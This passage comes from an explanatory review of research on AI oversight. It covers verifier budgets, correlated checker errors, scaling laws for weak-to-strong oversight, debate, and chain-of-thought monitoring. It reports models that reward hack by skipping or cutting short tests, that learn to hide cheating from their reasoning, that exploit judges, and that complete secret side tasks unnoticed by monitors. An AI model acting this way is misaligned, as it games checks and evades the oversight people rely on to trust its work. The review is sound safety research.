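| Check each answer once | – | – | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Check each answer nine times | – | – | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The strongest-model rule does badly on MATH because the smallest budgets don't cover even one answer from the strongest model, so it submits nothing. At those budgets, SPLIT generated three answers with a small model and solved 36% of the problems, but any sensible builder would have done something similar. On CodeContests, where the checker was real, the rule was only 0.3 points behind SPLIT, which could easily be chance.

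Choosing the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost is the best rule if every model has the same price per token, but it falls 3 to 5 points behind on CodeContests under the other prices Iyengar tried. It probably picks cheap models that can't solve the harder tasks however many attempts they get. An equal mix of models probably fails because weak models mostly get stuck on the same problems as strong ones.

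On bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a fixed pass mark of 0.5 on the verifier's score cut the share of bugs repaired from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made only one attempt at each bug. The verifier rejected some good repairs, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT instead varied the pass mark with the number of attempts. It ignored the verifier when there was one attempt, set a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

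That advice is better suited to producing right answers than to catching wrong ones. Iyengar counts submitting nothing as a failure, just like submitting a wrong answer, so by this measure checking a single attempt can never help. The checker can remove right answers but can't add any. A builder who fears bad repairs might want a strict check most of all when there is only one attempt. The planner could allow for this by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer accepted.

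The best version of the planner also varied with the task. On the bug reports, one version fell 0.3 points short of the best arrangement. Another fell 2.4 points short, only slightly better than the fixed pass mark, which fell 2.6 points short. Most of the answers came from older models such as Llama 3, so the rankings might not hold for newer ones. The evidence therefore supports running a pilot more strongly than it supports any particular split.

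### When checking repays its cost

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares checking answers with producing more of them. A model attempts each problem several times. Either it submits its most common answer, or a copy trained to check solutions scores each attempt several times and submits the one with the highest average score.

A written check can be about twice as long as a solution. At that length, producing S solutions and checking each one V times takes about as much compute as producing S × (1 + 2V) solutions without checks. Eight solutions with 32 checks each therefore take about as much compute as 520 unchecked ones.

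With equal computation, voting was better than checking for most budgets. When an 8-billion-parameter model was tested on 128 competition problems, checking needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. Earlier researchers had mostly compared the two methods at the same number of solutions, which ignores the computation used for checking. Checking looks efficient by that comparison because it matches voting with a quarter as many solutions.

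Checking helped more on harder problems. On a more advanced mathematics competition, it nearly doubled the best score from voting, though it used 256 times as much computation. A trained checker needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation an untrained one did to reach the same score.

Voting's advantage probably doesn't carry over to most agent teams. Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number, but two good fixes for the same bug may have no lines in common. Voting also selects the most common answer even when it is wrong. The same model solved and checked the problems in these experiments, so the results don't show how much a stronger checker would help.

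Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a budget C as it grows. The best number of solutions grew roughly as C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. They conclude that solutions should grow faster than checks, which is correct only for checks per solution. Every solution gets its own checks, so the total number of checks grows as C^0.96. With 16 times the budget, the best split has about 5 times as many solutions and about 14 times as many checks, so checking takes up a larger share of the budget.

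Iyengar tried these exponents as another fixed rule. They were almost exactly right on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA, where more checking would have helped. Iyengar notes that Singhi and colleagues never proposed the rule for these settings. Both studies support checking more as the budget grows, as long as the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

A builder can also improve checks without using a strong model to do the checking. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 divided each task into parts and wrote acceptance tests for every part. The much cheaper GPT-4o-mini did the work. Some of the tests were short programs, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the work passed the others.

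On a set of hard programming tasks, the team scored 28.4% both without a checker and with a general-purpose one that judged the work against the worker's instructions. With the supervisor's own tests, the team scored 40.5%, compared with 36.5% for GPT-4.1 working alone. The general-purpose checker did raise scores on the other four benchmarks, by 8 to 30 points. Still, a strong supervisor seems able to make a cheap checker much better by telling it what to look for.

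The tests inherit the supervisor's mistakes, however, and they can be too strict because an answer had to pass all of them. When Claude Sonnet 4 supervised on questions that required facts from several articles, its tests produced a score of 64.6%, compared with 79.0% for the general-purpose checker. Rejected right answers may explain part of the loss. If seven tests each pass right answers 95% of the time and err independently, only about 70% of right answers pass all seven.

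### Judging work that has no answer key

Pilot runs and trained checkers depend on someone knowing which answers are right. For much of the work that AI teams might do, such as planning research, nobody can look up the right answer. The builder might hope that the model with the best general scores is also the best judge.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

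Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of 50%, the score expected from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test can't rank the models, but it gives fairly good evidence that the best of them did worse than the researchers.

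Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, so the final pairs are ones on which people who had talked to each other found it relatively easy to agree. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time for either might change the result. Fable did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

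Models can do much better at research when they see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments. The estimate comes from eight tasks, and the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15-fold to more than fourfold.

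The two tests measure success differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Sherburn's score depends on how the experiments turned out, while the *TASTE* score depends on researchers' opinions of proposals that nobody has carried out. A model could be right where those researchers are wrong. Still, a builder who wants a checker to apply human experts' standards can't assume that skill at directing experiments is enough.

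Results from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, give another reason for caution. Epoch tests models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades their output by the standard it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met that standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of capability.

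A model might also judge its own work too kindly, because it recognises its own style or because it applies the same standards it used to produce the work. Hiding the author's name would not remove those shared standards, so a copy of the worker is a risky checker.

### Errors that the worker and checker share

The checker formula shows how much shared errors cost. Suppose a share c of the worker's wrong answers come from misunderstandings that the checker shares, and it passes these as often as it passes right answers. It passes the remaining wrong answers at a lower rate, f₀. Overall, it passes wrong answers at the rate

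f = ct + (1 − c)f₀

With the original worker, who is right 70% of the time, and a checker with t at 90% and f₀ at 10%, the results are:

| Share of errors in common | Wrong answers passed | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 26% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 80.8% |
| All | 90% | 70.0% |

A checker that shares a fraction c of the worker's errors can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 1/c, even if it catches every other error. If it shares a third of them, it can at best triple the odds, which is no better than the cheap checker in the first example. Money spent on the checker's general ability is wasted unless it also reduces the errors the two share.

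Iyengar's data on eight language models acting as judges suggest that shared errors are common. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random passed 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so a pass less than doubles the odds that an answer is right. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges.

Adding judges doesn't help with wrong answers that fool most judges, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. A majority vote of nine passes an answer that fools three-quarters of judges about 95% of the time, and one that fools a quarter of them about 5% of the time. On MATH-500, moving from one judgement to a majority of nine slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, fewer wrong answers fooled most judges, and the same change cut the share accepted by a quarter. This raised the team's success rate by about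 1 percentage point with 4 attempts and 5 points with 64.

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Across the 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models raised the share of problems solved by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. Across all the pairs of models that Iyengar compared on mathematics and programming, the estimated correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.96.

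These correlations show that the same problems are hard for different models, but the models may still make different mistakes. Gemma might detect that Llama's answer is wrong even when Gemma can't solve the problem. The judges' verdicts are more direct evidence about checking, but these figures pool all eight judges, so they don't show whether a judge from a different family than the worker catches more errors. A builder can find out by testing checkers from several families on the same set of the worker's answers.

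The builder should repeat the measurement whenever the worker changes. Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding by Stroebl and others that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's remaining errors probably occur more often in unusual cases that the tests don't cover.

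This can cancel much of the benefit of a better worker. In the first example, the upgrade raised the share of right answers from 70% to 80%. If the checker also began to pass 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the share of accepted answers that were right would rise only from 87.5% to 87.8%. For every thousand answers produced, the checker would accept 100 wrong ones instead of 90.

When a checker gives scores, the builder can sometimes adjust the pass mark to correct for the checker passing more wrong answers from a larger model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A test suite that only passes or fails answers has no mark to adjust, so the builder has to write harder tests.

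## A rating model of oversight: how far a weaker overseer can reach

A checker that is good enough for the current worker may be inadequate for a stronger replacement. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well this works as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat it.

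### From ratings to odds

In this model of oversight, every AI model has two Elo ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the adversary's, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind, because each 400-point deficit divides its odds of winning by ten.

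These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fit a curve that relates game skill to general ability. Below a certain level of general ability, a model can't play the game properly, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once a model plays as well as the game allows.

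All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple game. Two players take turns counting up, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The weakest models often broke the rules. The strongest found the winning strategy, after which extra ability gave them no further advantage.

The slope of the middle part shows how much general ability helps. With a slope of 0.5, a model that is 100 points better on Chatbot Arena is 50 points better at the game.

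### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues ran four more realistic games with 14 or so language models, matching each overseer against each adversary.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | How each side gains from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden opponent among them through discussion and votes | Both gain, overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges gain, debaters hardly change |
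| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a planted flaw | Adversaries start lower but gain faster |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI system at a fictional company | Overseers gain faster |

The flat line for debaters, which looks very good for oversight, may come partly from the design of the debate game. The same model apparently argues both sides, so a more capable model makes both the true case and the false one more convincing.

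Backdoor Code is closest to the work of a team that repairs bugs. More capable adversaries did better because more of their planted flaws worked, but they were no more likely to get a working flaw past the reviewer. An adversary that couldn't produce a working flaw in five tries lost automatically, so some of the overseers' lead came from the adversaries' poor programming. That part of the lead has probably shrunk, since the strongest model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

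### Which upgrade is worth buying

A better overseer is worth paying for where its slope is steep. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of catching an adversary, and the builder can afford a model that is 200 points better in general ability. The upgrade raises the chance to 76% if the overseer's slope is 1, but only to 57% if the slope is 0.25, and not at all on the upper plateau. A builder whose overseer has reached the plateau should spend the money elsewhere, or use a cheaper overseer that is also on the plateau.

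The model also shows what a better worker costs in oversight. If the worker improves by y points, the overseer has to improve by

x = y × (worker's slope / overseer's slope)

to keep the same chance of catching it. If the worker's slope is 1 and the overseer's is 0.5, a 200-point upgrade to the worker calls for a 400-point upgrade to the overseer. With the slopes reversed, 100 points would be enough. Backdoor Code is like the first case and Mafia like the second. In a game like Debate, where the adversary's line is flat, the builder could upgrade the worker without upgrading the overseer.

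This calculation applies to a worker that is trying to defeat oversight, not to one that only makes honest mistakes.

Builders can also redesign the game in the overseer's favor. A companion post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, recommends giving the overseer a starting advantage and a steeper slope than the adversary's. Dai and Mohammadi did something similar when they blocked edits to protected parts of the chip.

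The slopes may depend on how well researchers prompt the models. *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control* (2026) used newer models and a different index of general ability. It found that overseers gained faster with careful prompting and adversaries gained faster without it, though the margins of error were wide.

### Overseeing in several steps

If a trusted model is too weak to oversee the strongest model directly, a chain of overseers might be able to. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next strongest. In the bug team, a small trusted model might oversee a mid-sized one, which would then oversee the strongest worker.

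The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Engels and colleagues work out the case where both sides have a slope of 1. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, divided into n equal steps. Let a be the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead in the game over an adversary of the same general ability. At each step the adversary is D/n points more capable than the overseer, so the overseer trails by D/n − a, and the formula becomes

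P = [1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

These are the results for a gap of 800 points:

| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 600 points | 24% | 58% | 68% | 65% |

With an advantage of 600 points, a single overseer trails the target by 200 and wins 24% of the time. In a chain of four, each overseer leads its opponent by 400 and wins 91% of the time, so the chain succeeds 68% of the time. In a chain of eight, each overseer wins 95% of the time, but the chain has eight chances to fail, so its overall success rate falls slightly. Every added level brings another loss, as in Williamson's firm, but here it also makes the other levels' work easier, so adding a few levels can help.

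Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when an overseer and adversary with the same general ability would be evenly matched. In their simulations, a single step was also best when the adversary had the advantage. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap in general ability.

They then applied the method to the four games, using the fitted slopes. In the three games where overseers gain faster, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one is best for wide gaps because the adversaries eventually overtake the overseers.

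At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% for Debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, with Wargames the lowest. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. By a gap of about 1,000 points, success in those games is close to zero.

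All these figures are for one attempt, and the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. An overseer that succeeds 99% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once in 69 attempts.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the data. The models in the experiments had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines past that range and assumed that neither side plateaus. The true chances of successful oversight would be lower than estimated if overseers plateau, and higher if adversaries do.

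Arena ratings are also a rough measure of general ability, because people may vote for a pleasant style over a correct answer. Engels and colleagues suspect that this is why a few models did worse in the counting game than their ratings predicted. Even a better measure of general ability might not predict oversight skill in every field. In the *TASTE* experiment, some of the strongest general models were near chance at judging research proposals.

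The adversarial models were instructed to play that role, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at deception. Some models also tended to refuse the role, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused so often in Wargames that Engels and colleagues left it out. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided who won each wargame, so the ratings depend partly on which plans it judged plausible.

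Multiplying the chances is correct only if the steps are independent. If the same kinds of task defeat every overseer in the chain, the failures will tend to happen together, and the chain will succeed more often than the product suggests. But a small undetected fault in one model could make it a worse overseer of the next, so that the chain succeeds less often. The experiments tested only single steps, so they can't show which effect is larger.

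The slopes are therefore more useful to a builder than the percentages. The main practical lesson is to measure how much a better overseer helps on the work in question before paying for one.

### Weaker judges of debates

Researchers have run several further tests of debate with newer models. Usually, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers often compare this with "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer. Engels and colleagues didn't let the judge see the source text, so debaters could help just by reporting its contents. A harder test is whether debate helps a judge that can already see the text.

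Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran this test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem. The same model, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table gives the gains in points of macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally.

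| Strong model | Weaker judge | Work | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In the three pairs that improved, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

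Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually worked through the critic's claims. In the two that didn't, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In the reviewed sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

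Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that improved were also the most capable. The findings still suggest an inexpensive test. Before paying for a critic, a builder can give the critic and the judge the same answers, some of them wrong, and see whether the critic does better. One critique is enough, at least when the models aren't learning from the result, because further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

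In the pairs that improved, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The weaker judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability, which is useful against mistakes. But if the critic had deliberately hidden a problem, the judge might have missed it.

The judge contributed even less in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. When the models had to defend their first answers, weak judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. When the models could change their minds and look for the exact point they disagreed on, the judges were right 62.1% of the time.

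However, the strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always taking the better model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. Their method therefore lets strong models correct each other's mistakes, but gives little protection against two models that share a wrong belief or both try to mislead. Its advantage also disappeared with stronger judges, which scored about 3 points higher with ordinary debate.

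### Human judges and panels

People may benefit more from debates than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to judge claims about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing each side. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single consultant didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

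The study's title slightly overstates the contrast. The AI judges probably already knew many of the facts, so they had less room to improve. Most of the commercial models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it. When Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to start from a general belief about the topic that was false in half the cases, debate significantly improved two of the five commercial models.

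Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Letting the judges discuss the case helped only if they were different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. When the judges are copies of one model, counting independent votes is therefore safer than making them agree.

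### When the models learn from the judge

The debaters in these experiments followed prompts and were not trained on the verdicts. Training is a harder test because the model gets many chances to discover what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. They rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same during training.

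When the model trained without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge to reject the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

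That gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop. However, debate training took longer to reach peak accuracy and was harder to keep stable.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to exploit this judge sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge. A builder who can't use a better judge might get some of the same protection by adding another round of argument.

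The critic learned to exploit the judge too. By the end of training, it rarely admitted that a solution was correct, even when its instructions told it to. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge.

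These results give reason to doubt the flat line for debaters in the rating model. Debaters that only followed prompts got no better at defeating the judge as their general ability rose, but a model can learn to defeat the judge if training rewards it for doing so. A developer who uses the same judge to train a worker and later to oversee it may have taught the worker which errors that judge misses.

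## Weaker monitors reading stronger models' reasoning

A weak monitor reading a stronger worker's chain of thought may have an easier job than a weak judge in a debate. The worker writes its chain of thought to solve the problem and often states its plans openly, whereas a debater writes to persuade the judge, who has to work out whether a convincing argument is also true. A model that couldn't do the work itself might still understand when the worker writes that it plans to skip the tests. If so, a builder could use a cheap, trusted model as the monitor and save the strongest model for another role.

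### GPT-4o and a stronger coding model

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of this idea. GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model that OpenAI was still training and that was then the company's most capable. The model had to add features to programs until all the tests passed. It learned two ways to game the score instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. It either ended the program before all the tests had run or made the testing software skip a test.

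Both tricks leave distinctive text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple text search and use the results as an answer key.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that matched one of the two tricks. It understates how good both monitors were, because an alarm about any other kind of cheating counts as a false alarm.

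GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker programmer, also caught some of the cheating. In one case that GPT-4o detected, the model had written that a real solution would be hard and that it could make a checking function always return "true". A monitor can recognize this as cheating without being a good programmer.

But the answer key contains only tricks that a text search can find, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about subtle ones. Baker and colleagues found few that escaped the monitor, but they didn't look systematically. They also rewarded a model for reasoning that didn't alarm the monitor. This helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Penalising a worker in training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, as the deterrence condition suggests, is therefore risky if the alarms depend on the worker's reasoning.

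### Scoring how well a monitor can read a model

OpenAI followed this with a much broader study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026). It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated, so monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent.

The 13 evaluations measure this in three ways. Some make one change to a task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model followed. In the rest, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

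They score monitors as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* does, multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. This is the highest score possible by guessing, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than guessing.

Evaluations that add a hint need extra care because many hints make no difference to the answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the published evaluations to a new model, compares responses with and without the hint, keeps the cases where the hint had an effect, and scores the monitor on separate responses. Reusing the first responses would favour cases where the hint only seemed to matter by chance.

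OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that when different models monitored GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning models did better when they thought for longer. A builder who can't use a stronger monitor can therefore get some of the benefit by giving a weak one more time to think.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and answers. In tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, extra thinking by the monitor also raised the score faster when the monitor could read the reasoning. More thinking helps a monitor little if the log contains no clues. The reasoning isn't always informative, though. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them.

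Guan and colleagues also tried asking the worker a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The worker could still see its earlier reasoning, and the monitor read the new reasoning that the worker wrote before replying. This improved detection, especially when the worker had thought only briefly the first time. Detection improved less when the monitor saw only the reply, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than they admitted in their answers. These results are preliminary, but the method suits a limited budget because the builder can ask the extra question only in doubtful cases.

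### A smaller worker that thinks longer

A builder can also make monitoring easier by changing the worker. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models whose amounts of pretraining varied about a hundredfold. They gave every model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They then ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models of equal capability.

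A large model that thinks briefly can be about as capable as a small one that thinks at length, but the small one is easier to monitor. The large model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Choosing the small model can mean slightly worse results and more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Suppose a large worker fixes a bug with 2,000 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million, while a small one needs 20,000 tokens at $2 per million. The reasoning costs $0.02 with the large worker and $0.04 with the small one. A monitor that costs $1 per million tokens adds $0.002 for the large worker and $0.02 for the small one, bringing the totals to $0.022 and $0.06. The monitor accounts for 9% of the total with the large worker and 33% with the small one, because it reads ten times as many tokens while the cost of the reasoning only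 doubles. The user also waits longer with the small worker, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

The comparison used one training run per model size, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) also finds that larger models can depend more on their written reasoning. It tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, none of which could solve problems of four or more steps internally. On those problems, the larger models followed their written steps more consistently.

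Both findings can be true. A larger model has less need to write out its reasoning on problems it can solve internally, but it still has to on harder ones. A strong worker's written reasoning is therefore probably least informative on easy tasks, where the builder also gains least from using a strong worker. Monitoring can fail on hard tasks too, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

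### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems with one of two loopholes. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In the other, the marking program accepted any negative number. The models learned to use the loopholes while writing reasoning that looked like an honest attempt. One model worked out an answer of 22 and then submitted −22.

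Among monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at identifying cheating by each of the eight cheating models, but the 72B monitor was only slightly better than the 14B one. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch. In one test, the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning, and stronger models probably make fewer of these.

Wang and colleagues used a 72B monitor to watch much smaller models, so they didn't test weak models watching strong ones. Their results do show that a large lead in capability isn't enough if the worker's reasoning doesn't reveal the cheating. The monitor did badly when the hint gave the answer directly, such as "12", but it could catch the cheating when the hint was a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, because the worker then had to write out some of the steps.

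Another proposed test doesn't need a stronger monitor. It cuts off the worker's reasoning at various points and makes the worker answer immediately. An honest worker usually needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer, while one that copied the answer can give it almost from the start.

The cut-off test and the monitor were compared by F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision and runs from 0 to 1. Against a 3B model that had learned to copy hidden answers, the test scored close to 1 on mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. On programming, the test scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. For this kind of cheating, a builder should pay for rerunning the worker before paying for a larger monitor. The test works only if cheating takes less reasoning than the honest solution.

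### Varying both the worker and the monitor

In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published tests of many pairs of agents and monitors. Each agent had an ordinary task and a secret side task, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. METR described only the ordinary task to the monitor, which read the log and estimated how likely the agent was to be doing something else. METR set the alarm level for each pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of honest runs.

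METR measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons completed more of them unnoticed. When the monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the agent's horizon and the monitor's helped predict how often the agent succeeded unnoticed. When the monitors could read it, METR had less data and the pattern was less clear.

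Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the average share of completed side tasks that the monitors caught from 52% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text. METR originally reported a gain of more than 50 points for GPT-5 and corrected the figure in July 2026.

Monitors of different ability failed for different reasons. GPT-4 Turbo didn't notice an agent downloading and running a tool that looks for security holes. GPT-4o noticed the same tool in a log but decided it could be part of the ordinary task. GPT-5 caught nearly every agent that used the tool. Its failures tended to come when the agent did most of the side task in its hidden reasoning and wrote only a short answer to a file. A more capable monitor might not have helped in those cases, because the visible log contained so little evidence.

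One agent fooled every monitor. It had to extract a password from another model while secretly copying a set phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a password guess, then wrote it in its notes as a candidate password.

Some weak monitors failed because the log was too long for them to process. This happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 23% of runs, and METR counted each of those runs as raising no suspicion. Including the agent's reasoning makes the log longer, so it can make the weakest monitors perform worse unless the builder splits the log into parts.

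These comparisons are quite uncertain. METR used only six ordinary tasks and nine side tasks, and about six honest runs determined each alarm level. In the worst cases, the margin of error spanned about 50 points. Most agents also did little to hide what they were doing, so the monitors might do worse against agents that hide it well.

### Questions from a weaker monitor

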